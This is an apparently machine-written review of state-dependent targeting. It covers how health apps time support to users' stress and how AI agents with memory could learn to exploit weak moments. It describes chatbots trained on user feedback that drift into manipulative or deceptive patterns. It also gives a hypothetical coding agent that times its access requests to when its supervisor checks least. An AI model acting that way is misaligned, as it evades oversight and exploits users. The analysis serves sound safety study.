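# State-Dependent Targeting by AI Agents with Memory: Evidence from Adaptive Health Interventions

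## What it means to time influence to a person's state

State-dependent targeting means choosing when or how to influence a person based on their momentary condition, such as stress, fatigue or loneliness. Health researchers have spent more than a decade building programmes that do this with users' consent, for problems such as smoking, physical inactivity and insomnia. The practice now matters for AI too, because chatbots and other AI agents keep information about their users between conversations. An agent with information about when a user feels low could use it to help them or to sell them something.

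In a hypothetical case, a woman four days into quitting smoking has just had a bad phone call with her employer. A chest strap records her heartbeat and breathing, software on her phone classifies the past few minutes as stressful, and the phone vibrates and opens a relaxation exercise. She has also been typing about the call to a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner. The app detects the distress in her messages and offers her a paid upgrade, so her stress has triggered both the exercise and the sales offer.

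The quit-smoking app follows a real design. *Sense2Stop* (Battalio, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which wearable sensors monitor for stress, a common trigger of relapse, and the phone prompts a stress-management exercise. The companion app is hypothetical, but advocacy groups have accused a real company of something similar. Their complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission alleges that Replika's bots send messages about upgrading during especially emotional or sexual parts of a conversation (Chow, *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, 2025). Replika did not answer Chow's requests for comment.

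### States and traits

Trait-based targeting, the more familiar practice, means choosing how to influence a person by stable characteristics such as personality, age or politics. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) discuss well-known cases of both trait-based and state-based targeting. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, said it had personality profiles of about 220 million US voters and could fit its messages to them. Such profiles do not track how a person feels on a given day. By contrast, an Australian newspaper reported in 2017 on a leaked Facebook document that described how the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was not for targeting advertisements.

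A system can use both traits and states, for instance by using someone's personality to predict how strongly a bad day will affect them. But evidence about one does not apply to the other, because traits differ between people while states change within one person over time. An experiment showing that personality-matched advertisements sell more would not show whether a stressed evening is a better time to sell than a calm one.

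To target a person's state, a system must also use its measurement of that state to change what it does. In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Mechanisms of Popular Mobile Apps for Individuals With Depression*, Teepe, Da Fonseca and colleagues (2021) examined 28 popular apps in 2020. Twenty-five collected some measurement from the user, such as a mood rating, but none used it to decide what to send or when.

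### The six components of a timed intervention

In health research, a just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) is a programme that adjusts the type, amount or timing of its support to a person's changing state. Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues divided such programmes into six components, which van Genugten, Thong and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health*. The distal outcome is the long-term goal, usually a clinical one. Proximal outcomes are the short-term effects that designers expect to lead to that goal. Decision points are the moments when the system decides whether and how to act, and intervention options are the things it can do then, including nothing. Tailoring variables are the facts about the person on which the choice depends. Decision rules specify which option to take for which values of the tailoring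 variables.

One programme in that review, an app for people whose depression involves rumination, shows how these parts work together. Five times a day, the app asks about stressful events in the past three hours. If there was one, the app asks what sort of event it was and whether it set off rumination. It then checks the person's answers to a daily activity survey to see that they are not, say, driving. If every condition holds, the app sends a message or exercise matched to the trigger, and otherwise it sends nothing.

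The same six slots describe the companion app equally well:

| Component | Quit-smoking app | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Distal outcome | The user does not return to smoking | Revenue from the user over months or years |
| Proximal outcome | Less stress in the next two hours | A purchase during or soon after the conversation |
| Decision points | Each minute in which the sensors give a reading and the user is available | Each message the user sends, and any time the app could send a notification |
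| Intervention options | A relaxation exercise, or nothing | An upgrade offer, a kind reply without an offer, or nothing |
| Tailoring variables | Stress estimated from heartbeat and breathing; whether she is driving | Signs of distress in her messages; how she responded to earlier offers |
| Decision rule | If she is probably stressed and available, prompt her, up to three times a day | If she is distressed and has bought at such moments before, make the offer |

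The quit-smoking column simplifies the trial a little. The trial's registry entry, reproduced on the clinical-trials site MedPath, lists stress in the two hours after a prompt as the main outcome and smoking lapses over ten days as a secondary one. Battalio and colleagues randomize whether a prompt is sent in a given minute, stressed or unstressed, because they want to use the results to work out what the rule for sending prompts should be.

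The two apps differ mostly in their outcomes and options. The companion app could use the same chest strap and stress detector, so an inspector who looked only at what each system senses would have trouble telling them apart. The requirement that the distal outcome be a goal the user shares comes from clinicians rather than from the framework.

The table also helps separate three questions that people often merge. The first is whether a system can detect a state, which concerns its tailoring variables. The second is whether acting on the state changes behaviour, which concerns the decision rule and the proximal outcome. The third is whether the change serves the person, which depends on the distal outcome and who chose it. An app could detect stress accurately and use it to sell more, yet leave the buyer worse off.

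Health programmes have not fully worked out how to time support to a person's state. Van Genugten and colleagues searched nine databases in 2023 and found only five self-described JITAIs for mental health. The designers of these programmes could cite evidence for the content of the support, mostly from face-to-face therapy, but not for the decision points and decision rules that make the programmes state-dependent. One programme, for stress in pregnancy, did not specify its decision points at all.

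### Vulnerability, receptivity and susceptibility

Two literatures use the word "vulnerable" for different things, which causes a lot of confusion here. In health research, a state of vulnerability is a period of raised risk of a bad outcome, such as a smoking lapse. *Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data* studied 45 smokers who wore sensors for three days before trying to quit, and fitted a separate model to each person's data. When a continuous episode of stress was simulated, the odds of smoking rose in all 45 models, immediately for some people and after a delay for others.

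Health researchers pair this with a state of receptivity, a period when a person is able and willing to receive, process and use support. The two may not coincide. Someone stuck in traffic after an argument may badly want a cigarette but be unable to do a breathing exercise. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes a quit-smoking trial, MARS, which for this reason ruled out any decision point at which the participant was driving or had switched on the phone's privacy mode. Van Genugten and colleagues add that a moment of stress can itself be a poor time to step in, and that a programme may do better to wait for a "state of opportunity". *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* describes this as a time when a person is open to healthy change.

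Writers on manipulation and law use "vulnerability" differently, to mean a weak point in someone's decision-making through which another party can steer them. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships (2025)* uses the word this way in its account of "vulnerability accumulation", in which an AI's memory grows into a map of a user's fears, temptations and insecurities, and so of where and how the user is "influenceable". This kind of vulnerability doesn't imply a health risk, since a cheerful person on payday may also be easy to sell to.

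A separate term avoids the muddle. Susceptibility is how far a given attempt at influence would move a person at a given moment, whether or not it helps them. If *a* is the attempt, *s* the person's state and *Y* the behaviour that the attempt aims at, then susceptibility is the size of the difference

P(*Y* | *a*, *s*) − P(*Y* | no attempt, *s*),

where both terms refer to what would happen to the same person in the same state. Vulnerability in the health sense is just the probability of the bad outcome in state *s*.

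A prompt may help least when a person is most likely to lapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smoker has a 30% chance of lapsing in a stressed hour and a 10% chance in a calm one, and that a prompt lowers these to 29% and 5%. The prompt reduces her risk by one percentage point when she is stressed and by five when she is calm. A system that had learned only to predict lapses would choose the stressed hour, when the prompt helps less.

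Susceptibility also depends on what the person is being influenced to do. The evening that makes the woman ignore a relaxation exercise might make her more or less likely to accept an upgrade. *ComBodied Agents (2026)*, a paper on AI agents that accompany a person through daily life, warns that an agent which knows when a user is lonely, tired or anxious can choose moments of "heightened susceptibility". This is plausible, but it needs to be tested separately for each kind of attempt. Unlike receptivity, susceptibility does not require willingness, so people can be very easily influenced by messages they would rather not get.

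### What a persistent agent keeps

State-dependent targeting needs little memory. A rule that sends a prompt after a few minutes of stress needs no other information about the user. Memory adds knowledge of how a particular person behaves in a given state. A persistent agent is an AI system that keeps such information across sessions and can use it in later decisions.

Commercial agents have two main forms of memory, according to *FORGETMENOT (2026)*, an audit of privacy risks from agent memory. One is a store of facts the agent has noted about the user, and the other is a history of past conversations that the agent can search or draw on later. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, Mistral and Replika all have at least one of these, and all except Mistral have memory on by default. Users can ask an agent to remember something, but agents also store things without being asked, so the woman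 in the example may never have told her companion to note that she gave up smoking on Monday. She can delete entries or whole conversations if she knows to look for them.

For timing, conversation history is probably more revealing than stored facts about a person. A note of someone's job and allergies allows trait-based targeting at most. A dated record of what a user wrote when upset, how the agent replied and what the user did next is close to the data a health researcher would collect to set a decision rule. The record can also cover a long time, and *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half (2026)* describes personalisation for a single user over days, months or even years.

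An agent's ability to start contact also matters. An agent that can only reply has to choose among the moments when the user opens the app, whereas one that can send notifications can choose any time of day. Susser and colleagues made this point about online advertisers, who can email or message people at "optimal moments" instead of waiting for them to browse past. An agent that only replies can still cause harm through timing, because if people tend to open a companion app when they feel lonely, they do much of the selecting themselves.

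### When timing becomes exploitation

Philosophers have mostly approached this problem through the idea of manipulation. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence on someone's decision-making. They distinguish it from persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's judgement, and from coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable option. They also describe manipulative practices as targeted and aimed at weaknesses in how people decide, but only the hiddenness is strictly necessary. Closer targeting makes manipulation more effective and so more worrying.

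The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people depend on reliable assumptions about why things appear in front of them, and that an influence is hidden when it violates those assumptions. This definition fits the two apps quite well. Someone who puts on a stress sensor every morning can guess why her phone is vibrating, but she has no similar reason to suspect that her companion app waited until she was upset to mention the upgrade.

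Susser and colleagues' discussion of Uber shows how much timing can matter. When drivers tried to log off, the company sent them messages such as a reminder that their earnings were $10 short of a round figure. Susser and colleagues judge this pushy but not manipulative, because the pressure is obvious and not significantly targeted. They would worry if the app secretly tied those earnings goals to when a driver's bills were due, so that the message arrived when the driver was desperate.

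But influence can also be wrong when it isn't hidden. Several philosophers think manipulation can happen in the open. Moti Gorin gives the example of an employee who openly tempts a co-worker, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse in order to beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues answer that this is not manipulation, because the co-worker knows what is going on. In their view, she is coerced if she cannot resist, and she has acted on bad reasons if she can. They may be right, but the employee is still taking advantage of her. Likewise, a companion app that announced "you seem stressed, and stressed people buy more" would be hiding nothing, but it could still profit from the user's stress.

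So it is better to define exploitation without reference to concealment, as acting on a person's susceptibility to obtain something that does not serve them and that they would reject on reflection. The reflection test draws on the philosopher Allen Wood, whom Susser and colleagues quote. Wood holds that manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people would stand by after thinking clearly and making no mistakes. An offer that arrives on a bad evening by chance is not exploitation, because the system did not act on the person's state. An offer that a system times to distress is not always exploitation either. If the woman would still want the upgrade the next morning, and it does her some good, then the app has not exploited her, whatever its owner intended. The same decision rule might exploit another user, so judging the rule would require looking at its effects across many users.

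Some help benefits a person in a way she would not endorse. Suppose the quit-smoking app finds that breathing exercises do little for a user, but that sending her a photograph of her daughter with a line about lung cancer at her worst moments helps a lot. She smokes less, but she would be furious if she learned how the app picked those moments. This is not exploitation under the definition above, since the result serves her. Susser and colleagues give a similar example. Your friends know that you plan to spend the evening drinking and that you agree you shouldn't, so they quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You stay sober, as you agree you should, but your friends have still manipulated you. In the view of Susser and colleagues, manipulation does real harm even when it is justified, and that harm has to be weighed against the benefit.

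*ComBodied Agents* distinguishes support from manipulation by four criteria: transparency, the user's endorsement, reversibility, and whose interests the intervention serves. The photograph does well on interests but badly on endorsement, which seems right. It also shows why the developer cannot be the only judge of what serves the user. Otherwise, any amount of pressure would count as help as long as the developer meant well.

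Health trials address part of this problem by having people choose the goal beforehand. In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025) enrolled only smokers who wanted to quit within 30 days, obtained their consent and let them leave at any time. Agreeing to a goal does not mean agreeing to every method, but the app could choose only from 76 mindfulness exercises and 40 motivational messages, which limited how much it could surprise participants. An agent built on a language model writes its messages as it goes, so it is much less clear what a person who signs up for its help has agreed to.

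## Why an agent with memory could learn to act at weak moments

In the example, someone wrote the companion app's rule for making offers to a distressed user. An agent could also learn this rule from training that rewards sales, without anyone writing it. The more good timing increases sales, the more strongly training would favor the rule, as simple mathematics can show.

### The agent's choice as a policy

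In machine learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a persistent agent at a decision point, the situation consists of the user's current state, *s*, and the stored history of that user, *h*. In the simplest version the agent has two actions, sending a prompt or holding back, where a prompt is anything that aims at a reply, a longer session or a sale. Let π(*s*, *h*) be the probability of sending one, and let *R* be whatever the training rewards. The extra reward from a prompt is

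τ(*s*, *h*) = E[*R* | prompt, *s*, *h*] − E[*R* | no prompt, *s*, *h*],

where E means the average. This is susceptibility again, with the user's history added and reward in place of behaviour. The average gain per prompt is then

E[πτ] / E[π] = E[τ] + Cov(π, τ) / E[π].

The term E[τ] is what the agent would gain per prompt by picking moments at random. The covariance is positive if the agent sends more prompts when susceptibility is higher. So if τ varies between moments and *s* or *h* helps predict that variation, a policy that uses this information gains more per prompt than one that ignores it. The formula has no term for distress or the user's interests. If relaxation exercises and upgrade offers both work best on a smoker when she is stressed, an agent sending either one gains by targeting those moments.

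For the agent to learn to target weak moments, prompts must be limited or have a drawback. Otherwise, it would do best to send one whenever τ is above zero, which might be all the time. In practice, people mute apps that prompt them too often. An agent that chooses between several messages can benefit from knowing the user's state even without these constraints, as long as the best message differs between states.

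Recommender systems with a similar structure already exist. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a language model predicts from a user's history how they would respond to a given item. The recommender then learns from these predictions by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The same language model is used for everyone and has to infer a new user's tendencies from an unfamiliar history. An agent that has learned from many people may therefore need only a modest record of any one person.

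### A worked example

Suppose a user is in a particular state, such as loneliness, at 10% of moments. A prompt raises the chance that the user complies by 12 percentage points in that state and by 2 points at other times. (These numbers are invented.) An agent that picks moments at random would raise the chance by an average of 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.0 points per prompt.

Suppose the agent has a detector that flags 70% of lonely moments (70% sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the others unflagged (80% specificity). In 100 moments, it flags 7 of the 10 lonely ones and 18 of the other 90, so 28% of flagged moments (7 of 25) are lonely. Prompts at flagged moments still gain an average of 0.28 × 12 + 0.72 × 2 = 4.8 points, which is 60% more than with random timing but less than the 12 points that perfect detection would gain.

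A clinic might well reject a detector that is wrong almost three times in four. A seller could use it anyway, because a false alarm only means making the offer at an ordinary moment, which still gains 2 points.

Rarer states are much harder to use. With the same detector and the same effects, the figures become:

| Moments with the state | Flags that are right | Gain, random timing | Gain, flagged moments | Gain, perfect detection |
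|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 3.0 | 4.8 | 12 |
| 5% | 16% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 12 |
| 1% | 3% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 12 |

When the state occurs only 1% of the time, nearly all the flags are false alarms and the detector is barely useful. This is somewhat reassuring about rare crises, but less so about everyday tiredness or boredom.

The table shows gains per prompt. An agent that prompted at all 100 moments in the first row would make 3 extra sales, compared with 1.2 from prompting only at the 25 flagged moments, so choosing when to prompt helps the agent only if it cannot prompt all the time.

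The example also assumes that the state raises susceptibility, which may be false, as it was for the smoker whom prompts helped less in stressed hours. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment with over 53,000 New York college students, some of whom got reminders to renew their financial aid. In the first year, the reminders raised the share who filed early from 37% to 43%. Aiming the reminders at the students least likely to file, who might seem to need them most, did very poorly. The reminders worked best on students with middling chances of filing, and using a model to choose half of the students on this basis captured about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

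Athey and colleagues compared different people rather than different moments, and their result doesn't hold everywhere. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found, across five datasets, that the link between risk and benefit varied by domain, though average effects were generally larger at higher risk. So an agent that only looked for people in difficulty would often do better than chance but sometimes worse. To do better reliably, it needs to know how people have reacted to past interventions.

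### What memory adds

Memory helps an agent most directly by giving it a record of past attempts and reactions. *SPAR* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of such a record in a live test with over 200,000 merchants on Alibaba's wholesale platform 1688. After each sales conversation, the agent writes a note on what happened, why, and what to try next time. The full system's conversion rate was 15.8% higher than a plain agent's. Without the notes on individual merchants, the rate was only 10.1% higher than the plain agent's, so those notes raised conversion by about 5%. The customers were businesses, and the test did not measure the effect of mood. The system also sets aside as noise any outcomes it attributes to circumstances, such as a merchant's budget cut, whereas a system built for state-dependent targeting would learn from them.

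The agent in *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) has a memory that comes closer to a record of weak moments. It sells motor insurance to simulated customers over ten years of annual renewals. For each customer, it keeps running estimates of trust, price sensitivity and readiness to decide, and scores how well each kind of appeal has worked. In years with a major or adverse life event, it used emotional appeals slightly more and logical arguments less.

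Kirti and colleagues also removed each type of memory in turn, and a language model's rating of the agent's persuasiveness fell from 4.1 out of 5 to between 2.2 and 2.6. They conclude that every type is essential, but the same underlying model scored 3.2 with no memory at all, so the drops probably have more to do with the system breaking when a part is missing. The live test is better evidence of how much memory helps.

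Memory also gives the agent a baseline for each user. A message at two in the morning is stronger evidence of a weak moment if the user is usually asleep by eleven than if the user is a nurse on night shifts. In the worked example, if this baseline raised the detector's specificity from 80% to 90%, the gain per prompt would rise from 4.8 to 6.4 points.

Finally, an agent that remembers an unfinished aim can wait. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) describes a retail assistant that chooses among five interventions, including "Hold", partly by forecasting what would happen if it stayed silent. That assistant considers one decision point at a time, but a persistent agent could hold an offer for weeks. Waiting makes a mediocre detector more useful because the agent can ignore all but the clearest signs. Suppose a stricter threshold catches only 40% of lonely moments but wrongly flags only 2% of the others.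 At 10% prevalence, 69% of flags are now right and each prompt gains 8.9 points. The detector flags only about six moments in a hundred, but that is enough for an agent with a single upgrade offer to make.

Some effects of memory do not depend on timing. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems and found more sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, than when the models read the earlier chats directly. Much of the increase came from the step that condenses conversations into stored notes. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles increased agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model is bad at building profiles.

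### Three origins of targeting

An operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, may order the targeting, as in the case of the companion app's written rule. The agent does what its operator wants, and the problem is the operator's conduct, much as with any other predatory sales tactic. A document or a line of code probably records the decision.

An agent may also learn to target weak moments through optimisation, without anyone asking it to. The clearest real example of a model learning about timing this way is fairly harmless. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. In a live test, the most heavily optimised version got 28% more hearts, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but its helpfulness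 score fell by 16%. The share of its responses containing "bye" also rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Users tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages with that word were twice as likely as average to get one. The model sometimes kept saying goodbye to users who were still typing.

The chatbot learned to bring about goodbyes, when people give hearts generously. This is very different from selling to people in distress, but if the reward were sales and the data showed that people buy more when distressed, the same training would find that pattern. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a worse result from simulated markets, where training models to win customers raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

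An agent might also use a person's state to pursue a goal of its own. For example, a coding agent might need a supervisor's approval before it can access a company's live systems. Its memory shows that he reads requests carefully in the morning but approves them with little scrutiny late on Fridays. If the agent is seeking more access than he would grant after a careful reading, it can delay the request until Friday evening. This example is hypothetical, but some experiments support the idea that training can instil goals nobody chose. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which systems with perfect accuracy in training pursued different goals once their surroundings changed.

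Discovered and self-serving targeting are alignment problems, meaning failures to make an AI system do what people intend. A law against ordering the targeting would not prevent either, because nobody gives the order. The two differ in who has an interest in stopping them. The supervisor's employer would want to know about the Friday requests immediately, but a company whose agent has discovered that lonely users buy more sees only that sales are up and has little reason to ask why. Carroll and colleagues point out that firms control access to their own systems and would suffer if anyone demonstrated manipulation in them.

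### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four axes, including incentive, to separate these cases from accidents. A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so increases its reward in training. One way to check for an incentive is to draw a causal diagram and see whether a path runs from the agent's action through the user's state to the agent's reward. Such a path exists if the agent is rewarded for sales and the effect of its actions varies with the user's mood.

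An agent may have an incentive to act at users' weak moments but too little data or training to learn to do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden when a system behaves as if the incentive were absent, and warns that a change in the training set-up can reveal it. An agent that now ignores users' moods could start to use them after an update meant to improve something else.

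Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning around how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not require consciousness. They suggest looking at whether the system adapts when the effects of its actions change. For example, if a user stopped buying when lonely in the evening and started buying when cheerful in the morning, an agent with intent in this sense would move its offers to the morning.

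Covertness is much the same as the hiddenness in Susser and colleagues' definition, and Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation probably requires it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as an example of manipulation that isn't covert. On one definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. This is difficult to apply to long-term changes in taste or opinion, because it is very hard to say what would have happened otherwise. It is easier to apply to timing, because an offer made at a weak moment can naturally be compared with the same offer at a randomly chosen moment.

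### When the agent can change what the person wants

The agent can alter the user's susceptibility as well as learn about it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that recommenders trained for long-run results have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) present a general model of this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of a learning agent has states of the world, actions, and one fixed reward function. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and give each θ its own reward function. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the world. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him the first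 one scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, so each one after that scores +100. If the agent scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, roughly as counting clicks does, the highest-scoring policy over three or more steps is to convert him.

They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than the agent could get without it, every optimal policy brings about the change when the horizon is long enough. Suppose a companion app gets 20 minutes of use a day from a contented user and 30 from a dependent one, but the pushy messages needed to make her dependent reduce her use by 200 minutes in total. An app that optimises over a month would make her dependent, while one that optimises over two weeks would not.

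One possible remedy, which the 2022 paper tests in simulation, is to define "safe shifts" in people's preferences, such as those that would have happened without the system, and to penalise departures from them. But this does not rule out state-dependent targeting. In the 2024 model, a policy counts as influencing someone's reward function only if θ develops differently than it would have if the agent had done nothing. An agent that waits until a user has a sad evening and then sells her something need not change θ. A rule against shifting preferences could therefore stop the app from making a user lonely but still let it profit from her loneliness.

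### Objections

Developers train agents not to manipulate people, which probably helps with crude cases. But in experiments with simulated users, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) found that such safeguards worked in some settings and backfired in others. Exploitative timing is also hard to catch, because a filter that checks messages one at a time will pass an honest, polite upgrade offer. The exploitation shows only in the pattern of when offers arrive, so training would have to penalise that pattern directly.

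If people quit apps that take advantage of them, and the reward reflects this, the agent has less reason to exploit them. But this constraint is weaker than one might hope. If people leave because they get too many messages, the agent should send fewer and choose their moments more carefully, which makes timing more valuable. Users may also leave late. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with an impulsive self, who moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals, and a thoughtful self, who otherwise decides whether to stay. The platform in the model wants its users to be happy but can observe only their engagement. As its content gets better at triggering the impulsive self, sessions lengthen and the platform's data show steady improvement, even though welfare can be falling. The user quits abruptly when the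 thoughtful self decides that visiting is no longer worth it.

Replacing a short-sighted objective with a long-term one could weaken the incentive but may not remove it. A long-term objective could discourage clickbait, which gets a click today but reduces trust later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason. However, Carroll and colleagues show in the 2024 paper that a longer horizon also gives an agent time to influence users more slowly and benefit from that influence, as with the dependent user. Long-term signals are also harder to train on. Han and colleagues warn that retention, for instance, can be much more difficult to model than hearts.

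Changing whose judgement counts doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or risks forbidding too much. An agent that serves the person's final wishes gains by talking her into being satisfied, while one that serves her initial wishes may hold her to them after she has legitimately changed her mind. Their most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as well as having no system, and in several of their examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

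Another of the eight treats one standpoint as authoritative, as does the reflection test for exploitation. Carroll and colleagues object that somebody has to choose the standpoint. A smoker chooses it herself when she enrols in a quit-smoking programme, but someone who opens a companion app to talk about her day hasn't chosen one, and the operator can easily substitute its sales target.

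## How well sensors and conversations reveal a person's state

The worked example of the lonely user assumed a detector that catches 70% of lonely moments and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Health researchers have built real detectors for stress, smoking and whether someone will answer a message. Their measured accuracy depends heavily on the label, which is whatever the researchers treat as the truth when they score a detector. The label for stress can be whether the person was doing a task designed to be stressful in a laboratory, but in daily life it is usually the person's own rating. For receptivity, the label is often just whether the person replied.

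### Predicting who will reply

For *Exploring the State-of-Receptivity for mHealth Interventions* (2019), Künzler, Mishra and colleagues followed 189 customers of a Swiss health insurer for six weeks. The participants used Ally, a chatbot that encouraged them to walk more. Ally opened each conversation with a greeting, mostly at random times within set windows of the day. The researchers counted participants as receptive if they replied within ten minutes, a limit taken from research on ordinary phone notifications.

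People replied to 21% of greetings on iPhones and 25% on Android phones quickly enough to count as receptive. Later replies brought the totals to 72% and 81%. The greeting gave no hint of what came next, so a quick reply shows that someone was free to chat, but not that they could use advice about walking. Künzler and colleagues excluded the 14 people who had replied least, so ordinary users would probably be a little harder to reach.

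Older participants and those who scored higher for neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, gave more quick replies. The link with neuroticism was small, at 1.1 percentage points for each extra point on a ten-point scale, and barely reached statistical significance. Gender had no significant effect.

The contextual factors mostly concerned the phone. People were more likely to reply quickly if the screen was on or unlocked and if they had used the phone in the past few minutes. They were less likely to reply if the battery was full, probably because the phone had been sitting on a charger. iPhone users replied more on weekdays, between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., and when walking rather than still. These signals are good evidence that a phone is in someone's hand. Künzler and colleagues did not examine mood or stress, so we can't tell from their study whether a bad day makes people easier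 or harder to reach.

They then trained models to predict quick replies and reported a gain of up to 77% in F1 score over a random baseline. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged moments that are right, with recall, the share of true moments that the model flags (another name for sensitivity). The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes out low if either is low. The baseline marks moments as receptive at random, as often as people really were receptive, so its precision, recall and F1 all roughly equal the share of quick replies. On Android, where the 77% gain occurred, that share was 25%, which implies an F1 of about 0.44. On iPhones the model reached 0.31 from context alone and 0.36 with age, gender and personality added.

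A cruder baseline, which marks every moment as receptive, is harder to beat. Its recall is 100% and its precision equals the share of quick replies, which gives an F1 of 0.35 on iPhones and 0.40 on Android. The iPhone model barely beats this baseline when it includes personal traits and does worse without them.

Precision is a better guide to how useful the model is. With traits included, precision was 38% on iPhones, against 21% for random timing. Out of 100 greetings, the model would flag about 19, of which about 7 would get a quick reply, and it would miss another 14 that would have got one. The model detects poorly by most standards, but an app that could send only a few messages a day would get nearly twice as many quick replies with it as with random timing.

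Some of this improvement may come from identifying users who reply often rather than moments when a user is likely to reply. Age and personality don't change over six weeks, so adding them to the model brings it closer to trait-based targeting. Künzler and colleagues tested their models by repeatedly training on nine tenths of the data and scoring the remaining tenth. If one person's messages fell on both sides of that split, the model could have used her age and personality scores to identify her and predict her usual reply rate. Still, models of this kind have some value in real use. Mishra, Künzler and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment*, used them to time Ally's messages and got up to 40% more receptivity than with random timing.

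### Inferring stress from heartbeat and breathing

Detecting vulnerability means measuring the person's body or mind. *cStress* (Hovsepian, al'Absi and colleagues, 2015) describes a widely used model that infers stress from a chest band. The band records the heart's electrical activity, the expansion of the chest and the wearer's movement. Software discards minutes with a poor signal or a lot of movement, because climbing stairs speeds up the heart much as an argument does. For each remaining minute, it finds the heartbeats and breaths and calculates measures such as the length and variability of the gaps between heartbeats, the ratio of breathing in to breathing out, and how far the chest stretches. A classifier, which the researchers trained on 21 people in a laboratory, converts these measures into a score for how likely it is that the body is responding to stress.

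On laboratory data from 26 other people, cStress detected 89% of stressed minutes and wrongly flagged 5% of unstressed ones, which is much better than the detector in the worked example. When 20 people wore the band for a week of ordinary life, its output matched 72% of their own reports of stress. Mishra, Pope and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Detection of Physiological Stress with Commodity Hardware*, found a similar drop with an off-the-shelf sensor, from an F1 of up to 0.87 in the laboratory to 0.66 in the field. They judged this sensor on par with clinical-grade ones, so better equipment probably would not close the gap.

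Some of the drop occurs because coffee, heat and excitement also affect the heart in daily life. Some also comes from the change of label. A laboratory task tests whether the model can recognise a body under pressure, while a questionnaire tests whether it can recognise what a person would call stress. A speaker's heart may race while she is enjoying herself, and someone who has worried about money all afternoon may have a steady pulse. A score of 72% doesn't show how many of the mismatches were detector errors and how many arose because the two meanings of stress differed.

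In *Finding Significant Stress Episodes in a Discontinuous Time Series*, Sarker, Tyburski and colleagues (2016) applied the cStress detector to 38 people in treatment for opioid dependence, who wore sensors for four weeks. The median F1 against self-report was 0.72, but individual scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.92. The five people with the lowest scores had also answered the questionnaires inconsistently, and the one with the lowest score of all had chosen "3" for stress in 173 of 177 reports. Sarker and colleagues take this as a sign of how valuable an objective measure is. They may be right, but the inconsistent answers also make it impossible to tell whether the detector works for those five people.

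The data also had long gaps. Participants wore the band for an average of 12.5 hours a day, and 10.5 of those hours produced a usable heart signal. Physical activity and recovery from it ruled out 30% of those 10.5 hours, which left a little over seven hours a day in which cStress could detect stress.

At the laboratory's 5% error rate, a person who was calm all day would still have about 22 minutes out of seven hours marked as stressed. Sarker and colleagues therefore looked for sustained episodes, using a method that stock traders use to spot trends. It compares a fast-moving average of the stress score with a slow one and marks the point where the score starts to climb. This produced about nine episodes per person per day, far too many to interrupt someone for. The researchers kept only episodes in which the score reached the top 5% of that person's own range, then set a minimum length.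 A minimum of 7.3 minutes gives one episode a day, and 13.5 minutes gives one every two days. A designer can therefore start with the number of prompts a person will tolerate and define a "significant" episode to match.

### Smoking and other rare events

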